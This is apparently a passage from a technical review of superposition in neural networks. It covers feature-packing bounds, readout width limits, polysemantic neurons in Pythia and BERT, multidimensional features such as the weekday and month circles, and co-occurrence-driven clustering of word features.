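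For the pentagon, with d = 5 and m = 2, the minimum total overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon reaches this minimum because each direction's squared cosine similarities with the other four add up to 1.5, and 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. Two antipodal pairs at right angles also reach their minimum, which is 4 for d = 4. The bound concerns only the total overlap, not whether it is concentrated, as in the pairs, or spread out, as in the pentagon.

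Dividing the total by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the average squared overlap. The largest overlap, μ, cannot be smaller than the square root of that average:

μ ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of d directions in m dimensions. For m = 4,096 and d = 128,000 it is about 0.015, almost the same as the typical overlap of two random directions, 1/√m. Random directions are therefore close to optimal on average, but their largest overlap is around 0.1.

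An arrangement can reach the Welch bound only if all its overlaps have the same size. The triangle reaches its bound of 0.5, but the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, above its bound of 0.61. According to an older theorem that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, unless d is m + 1 or 2m, d directions in m dimensions can reach the bound only if 1/μ is an odd integer, where μ is the size of the overlaps. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, 1/μ would be 65.05, so they cannot reach the bound exactly.

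Reading a feature with weights other than its own direction doesn't lower the minimum. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the squared interference terms add up to at least d(d − m)/m for any linear readout scaled to pass each feature's own value at full strength.

They then measured how close real sets of directions come to this minimum under the best such readout. Random directions exceeded it by at most 0.05 percent, so being close to the minimum is not evidence that training produced a clever arrangement. All 40 released decoder matrices they examined, most of them from sparse autoencoders, exceeded it by 0.6 to 20 percent. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model exceeded it by only 0.4 to 0.7 percent, so the larger excesses in the released matrices seem to come from what the model has learned.

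### A simple guarantee and how far it reaches

If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference in any readout is at most kμ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two feature directions. As long as kμ is below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 separates features with value 1 from absent ones. With μ at the Welch bound of 0.0154, this works for up to 32 active features. With 128,000 random directions, whose largest overlap is about 0.1, it works for only four or five.

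When d is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to 1/√m, so the guarantee requires m to be at least about 4k². For 100 active features, it requires a width of about 40,000, even with an ideal arrangement.

The guarantee assumes that all active features overlap the one being read by the maximum amount and in the same direction. For some arrangements, it is exact. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied yes/no features whose directions all overlap equally, with each feature read along its own direction using a freely chosen bias. With 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap has magnitude 1/7, and the readout identifies the active features in every combination of up to three. No choice of biases makes it work for every combination of four, yet the same readout identifies the features in an example with six active. The limit that holds for every input is therefore much lower than the limit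 for many individual inputs.

### Why one fixed linear readout needs a width of nearly k²

These limits apply to readouts along the features' own directions. Other weights can sometimes remove interference entirely. In the French question example, the directions for "is in French", (1, 0), and "is a question", (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Readout weights of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both values exactly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. If a third feature, "mentions a bridge", is added in the same plane, no such weights exist, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to two different directions in a plane.

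Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, settled how much freely chosen weights can help. They allow any feature directions w_i and any readout weights u_i, and require every readout to be within a tolerance ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features. For a fixed tolerance, the smallest sufficient width grows

- at most in proportion to k² log d, and
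- at least in proportion to (k²/log k) log(d/k).

The width needed grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, k, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. For a fixed k, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the width.

If all overlaps are below ε/k, the interference from k active features stays below ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of about 4k² ln(d)/ε², which gives an upper limit on the width needed. For d = 128,000 features and a tolerance of 0.5, that is roughly 188k², so a width of 4,096 is enough for four active features. A million times as many features would require only about 2.2 times the width, but doubling the number of active features would quadruple it.

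The lower limit is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every choice of directions and weights. It uses the table with entries u_i · w_j, which give the response of readout i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since a feature that is active alone with value 1 has to read about 1. No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size, because k of them would have the same sign, and an input with only those k features active would push the readout above ε or below −ε even though feature i is absent.

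Garg and colleagues show that a layer that is too narrow forces such a row to exist. The table has rank at most m, because everything passes through m coordinates. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. If m is too small, every group of about d/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k. If we draw a line between the features in every such pair, Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there are at least 2kd lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the table, and the table has d rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries, which is the contradiction. The square in k² comes from Alon's theorem, in which the required rank grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, here ε/k.

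The lower limit describes how the required width grows, up to an unspecified constant, and it doesn't hold for every k. For d = 128,000 and a tolerance just below 0.5, its conditions are met only up to k = 18. Some restriction on k is unavoidable, because a width of d is always enough to give every feature its own dimension.

Garg and colleagues prove the same lower limit for yes/no features when a bias and a ReLU follow the weighted sum. This is compatible with the large benefit of the ReLU in the toy model, which was measured by squared error averaged over inputs. A ReLU removes a lot of interference on common inputs, but if the weighted sum is larger for an input without the feature than for an input with it, the ReLU cannot correct the order.

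The freedom to choose readout weights also makes cosine similarity harder to interpret. Garg and colleagues construct features that a linear readout can recover even though their directions are almost parallel. They start from nearly orthogonal directions and add the same large vector to each. If the added vector is three times as long as the originals, any two of the resulting directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The readout weights are nearly orthogonal to the added vector, so it has little effect on the readout. The shared component in GPT-2's token vectors could be harmless in the same way. The construction needs long vectors and a greater width, and it is impossible when the directions and the readout weights both have lengths close to 1.

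### Sparse optimization needs less width

The activation vector can contain enough information to determine all feature values even when no fixed weighted sum extracts them. Compressed sensing recovers the values by finding, among all lists of values that would produce the observed h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this requires a width of order only k log(d/k).

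This is consistent with the k² result because the two results allow different decoders. Both cover every combination of k features, and the same random directions can work for both. A linear readout must use the same weights whichever other features are active. The search fits all the features jointly, so the part of a readout explained by one feature doesn't have to count as evidence for another.

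A simpler procedure, matching pursuit, finds the feature direction that best matches h, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Each subtraction removes a source of interference from later readouts.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues compared their toy model with compressed sensing and noted that the model's decoder is much less powerful than a general recovery algorithm. Garg and colleagues' theorem shows how much more width a model can need because of this weaker decoder.

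*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested whether the choice of decoder matters for trained models. It compared sparse autoencoders that choose their active latents in a single pass with ones that use matching pursuit, allowing each up to 32 active latents. On the image model CLIP, matching pursuit raised the R² of the reconstruction from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, R² was 0.999 either way, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions increased the model's prediction error by 0.10 with the single pass and by 0.04 with matching pursuit. These gains suggest that single-pass encoders miss some recoverable information, but they don't show that the language model itself decodes its features step by step.

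### Typical inputs instead of the worst one

A guarantee for every combination of k features includes combinations that never occur, such as a set chosen because all its members interfere with the same readout. With random directions, the typical interference is only √(k/m). Vompa shows that for any one set of k active features, chosen independently of the directions, all d readouts are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

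m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

The required width is now proportional to k instead of k². For m = 4,096, d = 128,000, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the formula allows 30 active features, compared with four for a guarantee that covers every combination. Quadrupling the width raises these limits to 120 and nine.

The table compares how the requirements grow for d = 128,000. It leaves out the constants, which differ between the results, so the numbers are not actual widths.

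| Decoder | Inputs covered | Growth of the width | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readout | Every combination | k² ln d | 1,176 | 117,600 |
| Fixed linear readout, random directions | Almost all combinations | k ln d | 118 | 1,176 |
| Sparse optimization | Every combination | k ln(d/k) | 95 | 715 |

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar contrast for given directions instead of random ones. If the overlaps are small and evenly spread, and yes/no features are active independently of one another, a readout with suitable biases almost always identifies the active features when their number is well below m/log d. A readout can identify every combination of active features only when their number is at most of order √m, at least for directions with equal overlaps.

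The factor ln d comes from requiring all d readouts to be accurate at once. In the earlier example with 100 active features and a width of 4,096, only about one in 1,500 inactive features had a readout above 0.5. But with 128,000 features, this means almost 90 false detections alongside the 100 active features.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of up to 34 million latents were active on an average token. At k = 300, Vompa's formula gives a required width of about 54,000, nearly three times the width of PaLM. A model of ordinary width with that many equally strong features along random directions would produce some wrong readouts. But real features differ in strength, and their directions are not random.

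The same readout can have a large average squared error relative to a feature's variance, and so an R² near zero, even when adding a threshold makes the feature easy to detect. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the capacity bound limits the total R² of plain dot-product readouts to m, and Shi and colleagues show that the same limit holds for the best linear readout. With 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average R² is therefore at most 0.032. Yet with 30 active yes/no features, the interference has a standard deviation of only about 0.09, while an active feature's readout is about 1, so a threshold at 0.5 almost never fails. R² is low because each feature is so rare that its own variance, about 0.0002, is much smaller than the variance of the interference, about 0.007.

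The required width also depends on how errors are counted. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied a layer that stores yes/no features along random directions and calculated the width needed to tell, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each pair has its own readout, which adds the two features' readouts and compares the sum with a threshold. When k grows much more slowly than d, a threshold of 1.5 requires a width of about 8k ln d for all answers to be correct with high probability. The width must be twice as large for the average number of wrong answers to approach zero. This is because each feature belongs to many pairs, so a single bad readout can make many answers wrong at once. Such failures are rare but add a lot to the average. Choosing the best threshold instead of 1.5 reduces the required widths to 2k ln d and 4k ln d.

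### Unknown directions and limited precision

All these results assume that the decoder is built for known feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that this is unrealistic for a trained network. The proved widths don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will find the right directions. Compressed sensing also needs every small group of directions to be nearly orthogonal as a group. Random directions meet this condition if the width is large enough, but the directions in a trained network may not.

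The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers. With unlimited precision, the number of dimensions alone would not limit how many features can be stored, since one number could encode any list of yes/no features in its digits. Shi and colleagues give a bound for limited precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least r to be distinguishable, then m coordinates can carry at most m log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits. Specifying which 30 of 128,000 features are active takes about 400 bits, which 4,096 coordinates could hold even at one bit each. The difficulty at these sizes is therefore extracting the information with a simple readout, rather than storing it.

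Rounding adds noise to every readout. If the rounding errors in different coordinates are independent, a readout direction of length 1 combines them into an error about as large as the error in a single coordinate. Vompa's bound allows such noise with a standard deviation of order ε/√(ln d) per coordinate. The combined error from noise and interference must stay within the tolerance, so rounding errors must be smaller in a layer with many active features.

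### Storing features and computing new ones

Computing new features from overlapping ones takes more width than storing them, because the network's weights also have to specify what to compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that compute D new features, each of which indicates whether a particular pair of input features is active. Storing D features, with a small fixed number active at once, takes a width of order log D. But the D outputs can come in D! orders, so specifying the task takes about D log D bits. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds on the order of m² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(D log D), and it can compute at most about m²/log m new features. This limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform every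 task of this kind; a single task with special structure may need less. Having too few weights also causes interference between features. There are 16 billion possible connections between 128,000 features in one layer and 128,000 in the next, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 17 million weights, so the connections cannot all be set independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal, preliminary note from Anthropic, call the resulting unwanted connections "interference weights". When they trained the same toy model twice from different random starting points, the useful connections were strongly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

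## Word-pair neurons: testing for superposition in trained language models

Testing for superposition in a trained language model means finding features, then working out how the neurons represent them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. They believed they had found the first example of neurons in superposition in a real large language model.

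### Probes limited to a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has a certain property. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If a probe with a single neuron does well, that neuron tracks the property closely, but if only probes with several neurons do well, the information is spread across them.

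"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupations of named people. In the layers it studied, a function much like the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This gives the neuron axes a special role, which they don't have in the hidden layer of the basic toy model.

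### "Social security"

Pythia processes "social security" as two tokens, although the pair means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs. For each one they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the pair and 8,000 ending in a pair that shares only one of its words, as "social media" does. They trained the probes to distinguish the two sets of passages using the activations at the last token.

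Many single neurons detected a particular word pair almost perfectly, but in a wider sample of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word combinations. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", a fragment of a longer phrase. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

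The activation of one such polysemantic neuron gives little information about the input, but the activations of several together can identify a word pair. In the model with 1 billion parameters, three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security" and mostly do not respond to pairs that contain only one of the two words. Each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But other inputs rarely activate all three, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the sample.

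Word pairs are especially easy to store in superposition because only one pair can end at any given token. In the notation of the earlier sections, k is 1, and two active pairs never interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues show that under this condition two dimensions are enough for any number of yes/no features. Let d directions of squared length s be evenly spaced around a circle, and let every readout have the bias b. The active feature's readout is s + b, which should be 1. The readouts of its two nearest neighbors are s cos(360°/d) + b, which should be 0. The solution is

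s = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/d)) and b = 1 − s.

For five features, s is 1.45 and b is −0.45, as in the pentagon that recovers yes/no features exactly. For 100 features, s is about 507 and b is about −506. Packing in more features therefore requires longer directions and more negative biases.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same combination of large weights and negative biases in the Pythia models, and found it mostly in the first quarter of the layers. They acknowledged that something other than superposition could have produced it. The construction also describes features that a layer stores, whereas the word-pair neurons compute theirs.

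### What the causal test covered

A probe can score well on neurons that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses a neuron, Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did this for neurons that track the context of a passage, such as whether it is in French or in the programming language Go.

In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised it by only 0.2 percent. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. These neurons seem to represent one feature each, which fits the toy model's result that important features get their own dimensions. This is uncertain because a random sample of text may not contain the rare features that these neurons also respond to.

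This test did not cover the word-pair neurons, so the evidence about them is correlational. This matters because removing single neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect. The network may have computed those facts earlier, or other neurons may hold the same information.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. The converse does not hold, because a neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has at least as many neurons as features.

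The simplest case is the 45-degree rotation from the first section, which makes neurons polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, "is in French" with direction (0.71, 0.71) and "mentions a bridge" with direction (0.71, −0.71).

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for French | Readout for bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no bridge | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
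| Bridge, not French | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| French and bridge | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to French and to bridges, yet a dot product with each of the two orthogonal directions recovers both features exactly.

A rotation works less well when a ReLU acts on each neuron. The ReLU would change the −0.71 in the table to 0, and both readouts for the input with only a bridge would then be 0.5. Training is therefore somewhat more likely to align features with neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this alignment by comparing the 50 best neurons in each of several early layers with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons detected word pairs better, which would not be expected if the features had been rotated arbitrarily.

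Polysemantic neurons can also result from the random weights a network starts with. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Two unrelated features may start out connected to the same neuron by chance, and training then strengthens both connections, even if the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues trace the effect to several causes, including noise in the neurons and regularization (penalties added to the loss to keep a network simple).

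A rough calculation shows how common such collisions could be. If each of d features starts out most strongly connected to a random one of m neurons, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m, and the expected number of colliding pairs is d(d − 1)/(2m). With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight pairs, even with 16 neurons per feature. Some collisions can persist through training. If two features have opposite signs on their shared neuron (an antipodal pair) and never occur together, separating them would not reduce the reconstruction error.

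People can also see a pattern in a neuron's responses even when the neuron doesn't represent a single concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT using four collections of text. For each of 25 neurons, they took the ten sentences from one collection that activated the neuron most, and two annotators looked for a pattern. The annotators also looked for patterns in the top sentences for 33 random directions and in 29 sets of random sentences, without knowing whether a set was random.

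| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns differed between collections of text. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one collection and sentences starting with a date in another. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be similar. A neuron can therefore seem to stand for several unrelated concepts without representing any of them. However, these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output, where there is less reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates than in the layers studied in Pythia.

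If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers, a standard measure counts this as two concepts, but the neuron may simply respond to the word. To test this, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations for 407 words with several meanings in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

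Their correction for this effect reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the GPT-2 neurons that the standard measure had labeled polysemantic. This is a cautious lower estimate, but most of the neurons kept the label. Shared words also can't explain why a neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Finally, a property may need several neurons because it is made up of simpler properties. A network could represent "is an athlete" with one neuron per sport, or "is a living female soccer player" with a separate neuron for each of the three parts. In both cases, a probe would do badly with one neuron and well with several, as it would under superposition. The "social security" neurons don't easily fit this explanation, since the other things they respond to have no obvious connection with the phrase.

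### Counting features against dimensions

Superposition fits the word-pair neurons better than the rival explanations do. But Gurnee and colleagues noted that conclusive proof requires finding more features than neurons, and 21 word pairs are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each layer of the model with 1 billion parameters. They argued that language contains enough features to make superposition very likely. GPT-3, for instance, probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). This is plausible, but it is based on what a model needs to represent rather than on a count of the features it does represent.

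Shi and colleagues measure such a count by the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that overlap and can be recovered by a single decoder, divided by the number of dimensions m. Orthogonal directions cannot have a packing degree above 1, however they are rotated. The packing degree also stays far below 1 with 256 features in 4,096 neurons, even if some features have collided by chance. It depends on the decoder, though: two rare features in an antipodal pair have a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU readout, but 0 with a linear one if the tolerance is below 1/2.

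Nobody has a verified list of features to count in a language model's hidden layers. Guha regards sparse autoencoders as direct evidence of superposition, because they have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model's layers have dimensions. That many directions must overlap, but researchers choose the number of latents before training, so a large dictionary doesn't by itself show that the model has that many features. Interpretable latents are better evidence if each corresponds to a different feature of the model. Ait Hou and Hwa found that, depending on the model and layer, 18 to 36 percent of the latents active on ambiguous words didn't distinguish between their meanings. One latent in GPT-2 responded to 232 different ambiguous words and was active on almost half of all inputs.

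In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The output layer allows a more direct test because the tokens provide a known list of features there. The section on token frequency returns to the output layer.

### Features with more than one direction

Counting directions also assumes that each feature has exactly one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude could be split into two independent features, and a set of dog breeds into many features that never occur together.

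Researchers grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B tasks such as naming the day two days after Monday. In the activation vector for "Monday", they replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but almost always failed the tasks, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

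Engels and colleagues extended the idea of superposition to features with more than one dimension. In their version, the activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, each occupying a subspace of one or a few dimensions, and these subspaces are nearly orthogonal to one another. They found few clear examples of multidimensional features and did not know whether others were rare or their method had missed them.

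Researchers also dispute whether the weekday circle is one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, as it should if positions between the days represent times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation vector along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

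When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation vector around the whole circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states. The construction for word pairs also places seven yes/no features that never occur together at seven points on a circle, so the circle alone can't show whether the model has one two-dimensional feature or seven features in superposition. A circle can also develop without being needed for calculation. The circle for months, for example, can arise from which words occur together, as the next section explains.

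The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model writes text with a fixed line width, it needs to represent how many characters the line already has to predict where the line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Capturing 95 percent of their variance takes six dimensions, even though a linear readout recovers the count with an R² of 0.985.

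The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own orthogonal direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts along one line, which would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position within those dimensions with the average position for another count changed where the model broke the line.

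Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found ten latents for this count in a crosscoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder. Each is active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts two latents are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Here the intermediate positions do have a meaning, since ten latents cover 150 counts. Ten directions in what is essentially a six-dimensional space have to overlap, so counting each latent as a separate feature would suggest superposition, even though all ten represent the same quantity.

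## Ten thousand words in a small autoencoder: why related features cluster

Overlapping directions can be useful when they represent neighboring values of one quantity, as they do for character counts. In the main experiments with the 2022 toy model, overlap was only harmful, because the features were independent. Those experiments don't explain why related features so often lie close together in language models. The Alignment Forum essay *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued that even a perfect list of perfectly described features would leave a model's activation space partly unexplained, because the location of each feature's direction also matters.

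Prieto and colleagues attribute much of this arrangement to features occurring together. They tested the idea with Bag-of-Words Superposition, a setup where the features come from real text but researchers still know exactly what they are.

### Real text with known features

A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. Prieto and colleagues divided WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia articles, into short chunks and recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in each. Each of the roughly 1.6 million resulting training samples is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, in which f_i is 1 if word i occurs in the chunk. Some experiments used chunks of 20 words, so at least 99.8 percent of the entries in those samples are zero.

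Each word is a feature, so the researchers know every feature and its value, as in the toy model. But Wikipedia's text, not the researchers, determines how often features occur and which ones occur together. In that text, a few words are very common, most are rare, and "December" appears near "Christmas" far more often than by chance.

The network has the same form as the 2022 toy model, a tied autoencoder in which the same directions store the features and read them back. Here d is 10,000 and the width m is at most a few hundred in most experiments. The interference in the readout for word i comes from the other words in the chunk. If words occurred independently, this interference would contain no information about word i. In real text, the other words are evidence about whether word i is present, and the network can use this evidence if words that tend to occur together have overlapping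 directions.

### When overlap helps

The smallest case again has two words in a layer of width 1. Each word occurs with probability p, and they occur together with probability q. If their directions are opposite and have length 1, the ReLU readout fails only when both words occur, and the expected total error is 2q.

The alternative is to give both words the same direction, with length 1/√2 and so squared length 1/2. If both words occur, each readout is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is correct. If only one occurs, both readouts are 1/2, for a total squared error of 1/2. Exactly one word occurs with probability 2(p − q), so the expected total error is p − q. Using the same direction gives a lower expected error than using opposite ones when q is larger than p/3, that is, when more than a third of the samples with one word also contain the other. For p = 0.05, the errors are as follows.

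| Samples with the first word that also contain the second | Error with opposite directions | Error with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent words) | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

When the words share a direction, half of each correct readout comes from the other word, which is constructive interference. This doesn't require a ReLU. In the last row, a linear readout has an R² of 0.89 for both words, whereas for independent words it cannot exceed 0.5. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction between incidental interference, where features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and structural interference, where they share dimensions because they are related.

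The 2022 toy model had already shown signs of this. Its correlated features were orthogonal when there were enough dimensions and side by side when there weren't. In dense data, correlated pairs merged into a single direction that represented their sum.

Most related words are less closely linked than those in the last row. Many texts mention December without mentioning Christmas, so positive overlap can cause false alarms. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove them. Suppose "Christmas" has a direction of length 1, its dot products with "December" and "day" are both 0.4, and its bias is −0.8.

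| Words in the chunk | Own signal | From the other words | Bias | Readout for "Christmas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas, December, day | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| December, day | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Christmas | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The bias cancels what the usual context adds, so the context alone doesn't produce a false alarm. But when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context, nothing offsets the bias and the readout is too low. The numbers in the table are invented, but in one of the trained networks the readout for "Christmas" on its own was also about 0.2, and words such as "December" and "day" helped raise it.

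### Why narrow layers and weight decay favor it

A network that relies on filtering needs a direction of length about 1 for each word it represents, because the word's own signal has to restore its value. The squared lengths of d such directions add up to about d. Constructive interference can work with much shorter directions. In the two-word example, the squared lengths add up to 2 when the words have opposite directions but only 1 when they share a direction.

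The general case follows from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which a dataset varies most. The best linear autoencoder projects the list of feature values onto its first m principal components. The table of dot products, WᵀW, is then a projection onto m dimensions, so its diagonal entries, the squared lengths |w_i|², add up to m. For 10,000 words and a width of 200, the total is 200 instead of about 10,000, and the average squared length is 0.02. A word with that squared length contributes only 2 percent of the value its own readout should have, and the rest has to come from other words.

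The linear solution loses all the variance outside the m components it keeps. If the features are independent and have equal variance, keeping m components is no better than dropping d − m features, as in the linear version of the 2022 toy model. When features are correlated, the first components contain more than an equal share of the variance, so m dimensions can recover more variance than m features contain.

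Weight decay, a common training technique, pulls every weight towards zero and so penalizes long directions. In the two-word example, it would make the shared direction better even for some values of q below p/3. Prieto and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay rely more on constructive interference.

A narrow layer has a similar effect because it makes filtering harder. With 15 words in a chunk and random directions of length 1, the interference in a readout is typically about √(15/200) ≈ 0.27 at a width of 200 and 0.14 at a width of 800. Filtering out the larger interference requires a more negative bias, which also removes more of the signal.

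Longer chunks also favor constructive interference. They contain more active words, which would normally increase interference, but the words also follow stronger shared patterns. As Prieto and colleagues lengthened the chunks, it took fewer principal components to cover 95 percent of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of what the ReLU network restored.

### Clusters of related words

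Prieto and colleagues looked for structure in the trained directions by plotting those of the 4,000 most frequent words with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a page while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. A language model had sorted the words into categories, and the researchers then corrected the categories by hand.

At a width of 200, the plot showed distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. At 800 the clusters were weaker, but they strengthened again when the researchers added weight decay. The comparison with and without weight decay is the most informative, because the width and the data stayed the same. UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are, but clusters also appeared with two other plotting methods.

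Words can cluster by meaning even when the network represents them poorly. Prieto and colleagues plotted the words with an R² below 0.3 separately, and these also clustered by meaning. In the network of width 200, the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network restored many of them only partly. The network probably stores a poorly represented word mainly along directions it shares with related words, which gives it a sensible position but leaves little to distinguish it from its neighbors.

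### The circle of months

In WikiText, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the other months also appear more often with their neighbours in the calendar. When Prieto and colleagues projected the twelve month directions onto their two leading principal components, the months formed a circle in calendar order. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with.

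Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the shape is a circle. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how many months lie between them, the principal components are waves around the year. If co-occurrence also falls smoothly with distance, the two strongest components are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle in twelve months. Month k therefore has coordinates cos(30° × k) and sin(30° × k), up to a common scale, so the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved this for simple word-vector models, where co-occurrence determines the vectors.

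The assumption is close to true for real text. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured co-occurrence in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence value for each interval between months predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. In the resulting vectors, neighboring months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with the ideal 30.

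Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on twelve artificial months whose correlations they set themselves. At widths of 2 and 3, networks with and without a ReLU learned similar patterns of overlap. At larger widths, such as 8, the patterns differed because the ReLU networks filtered interference instead.

For the months in WikiText, a linear readout reached an R² of 0.98, although no month's direction was orthogonal to all the others, so the months are in linear superposition by the paper's definition. The circle alone cannot explain such a high score. If the months were independent and equally frequent, two dimensions could account for at most a sixth of their variance on average, and the real correlations are far too weak to close the gap. The month directions must also differ in dimensions that the plot leaves out, and the circle is only the largest pattern they share.

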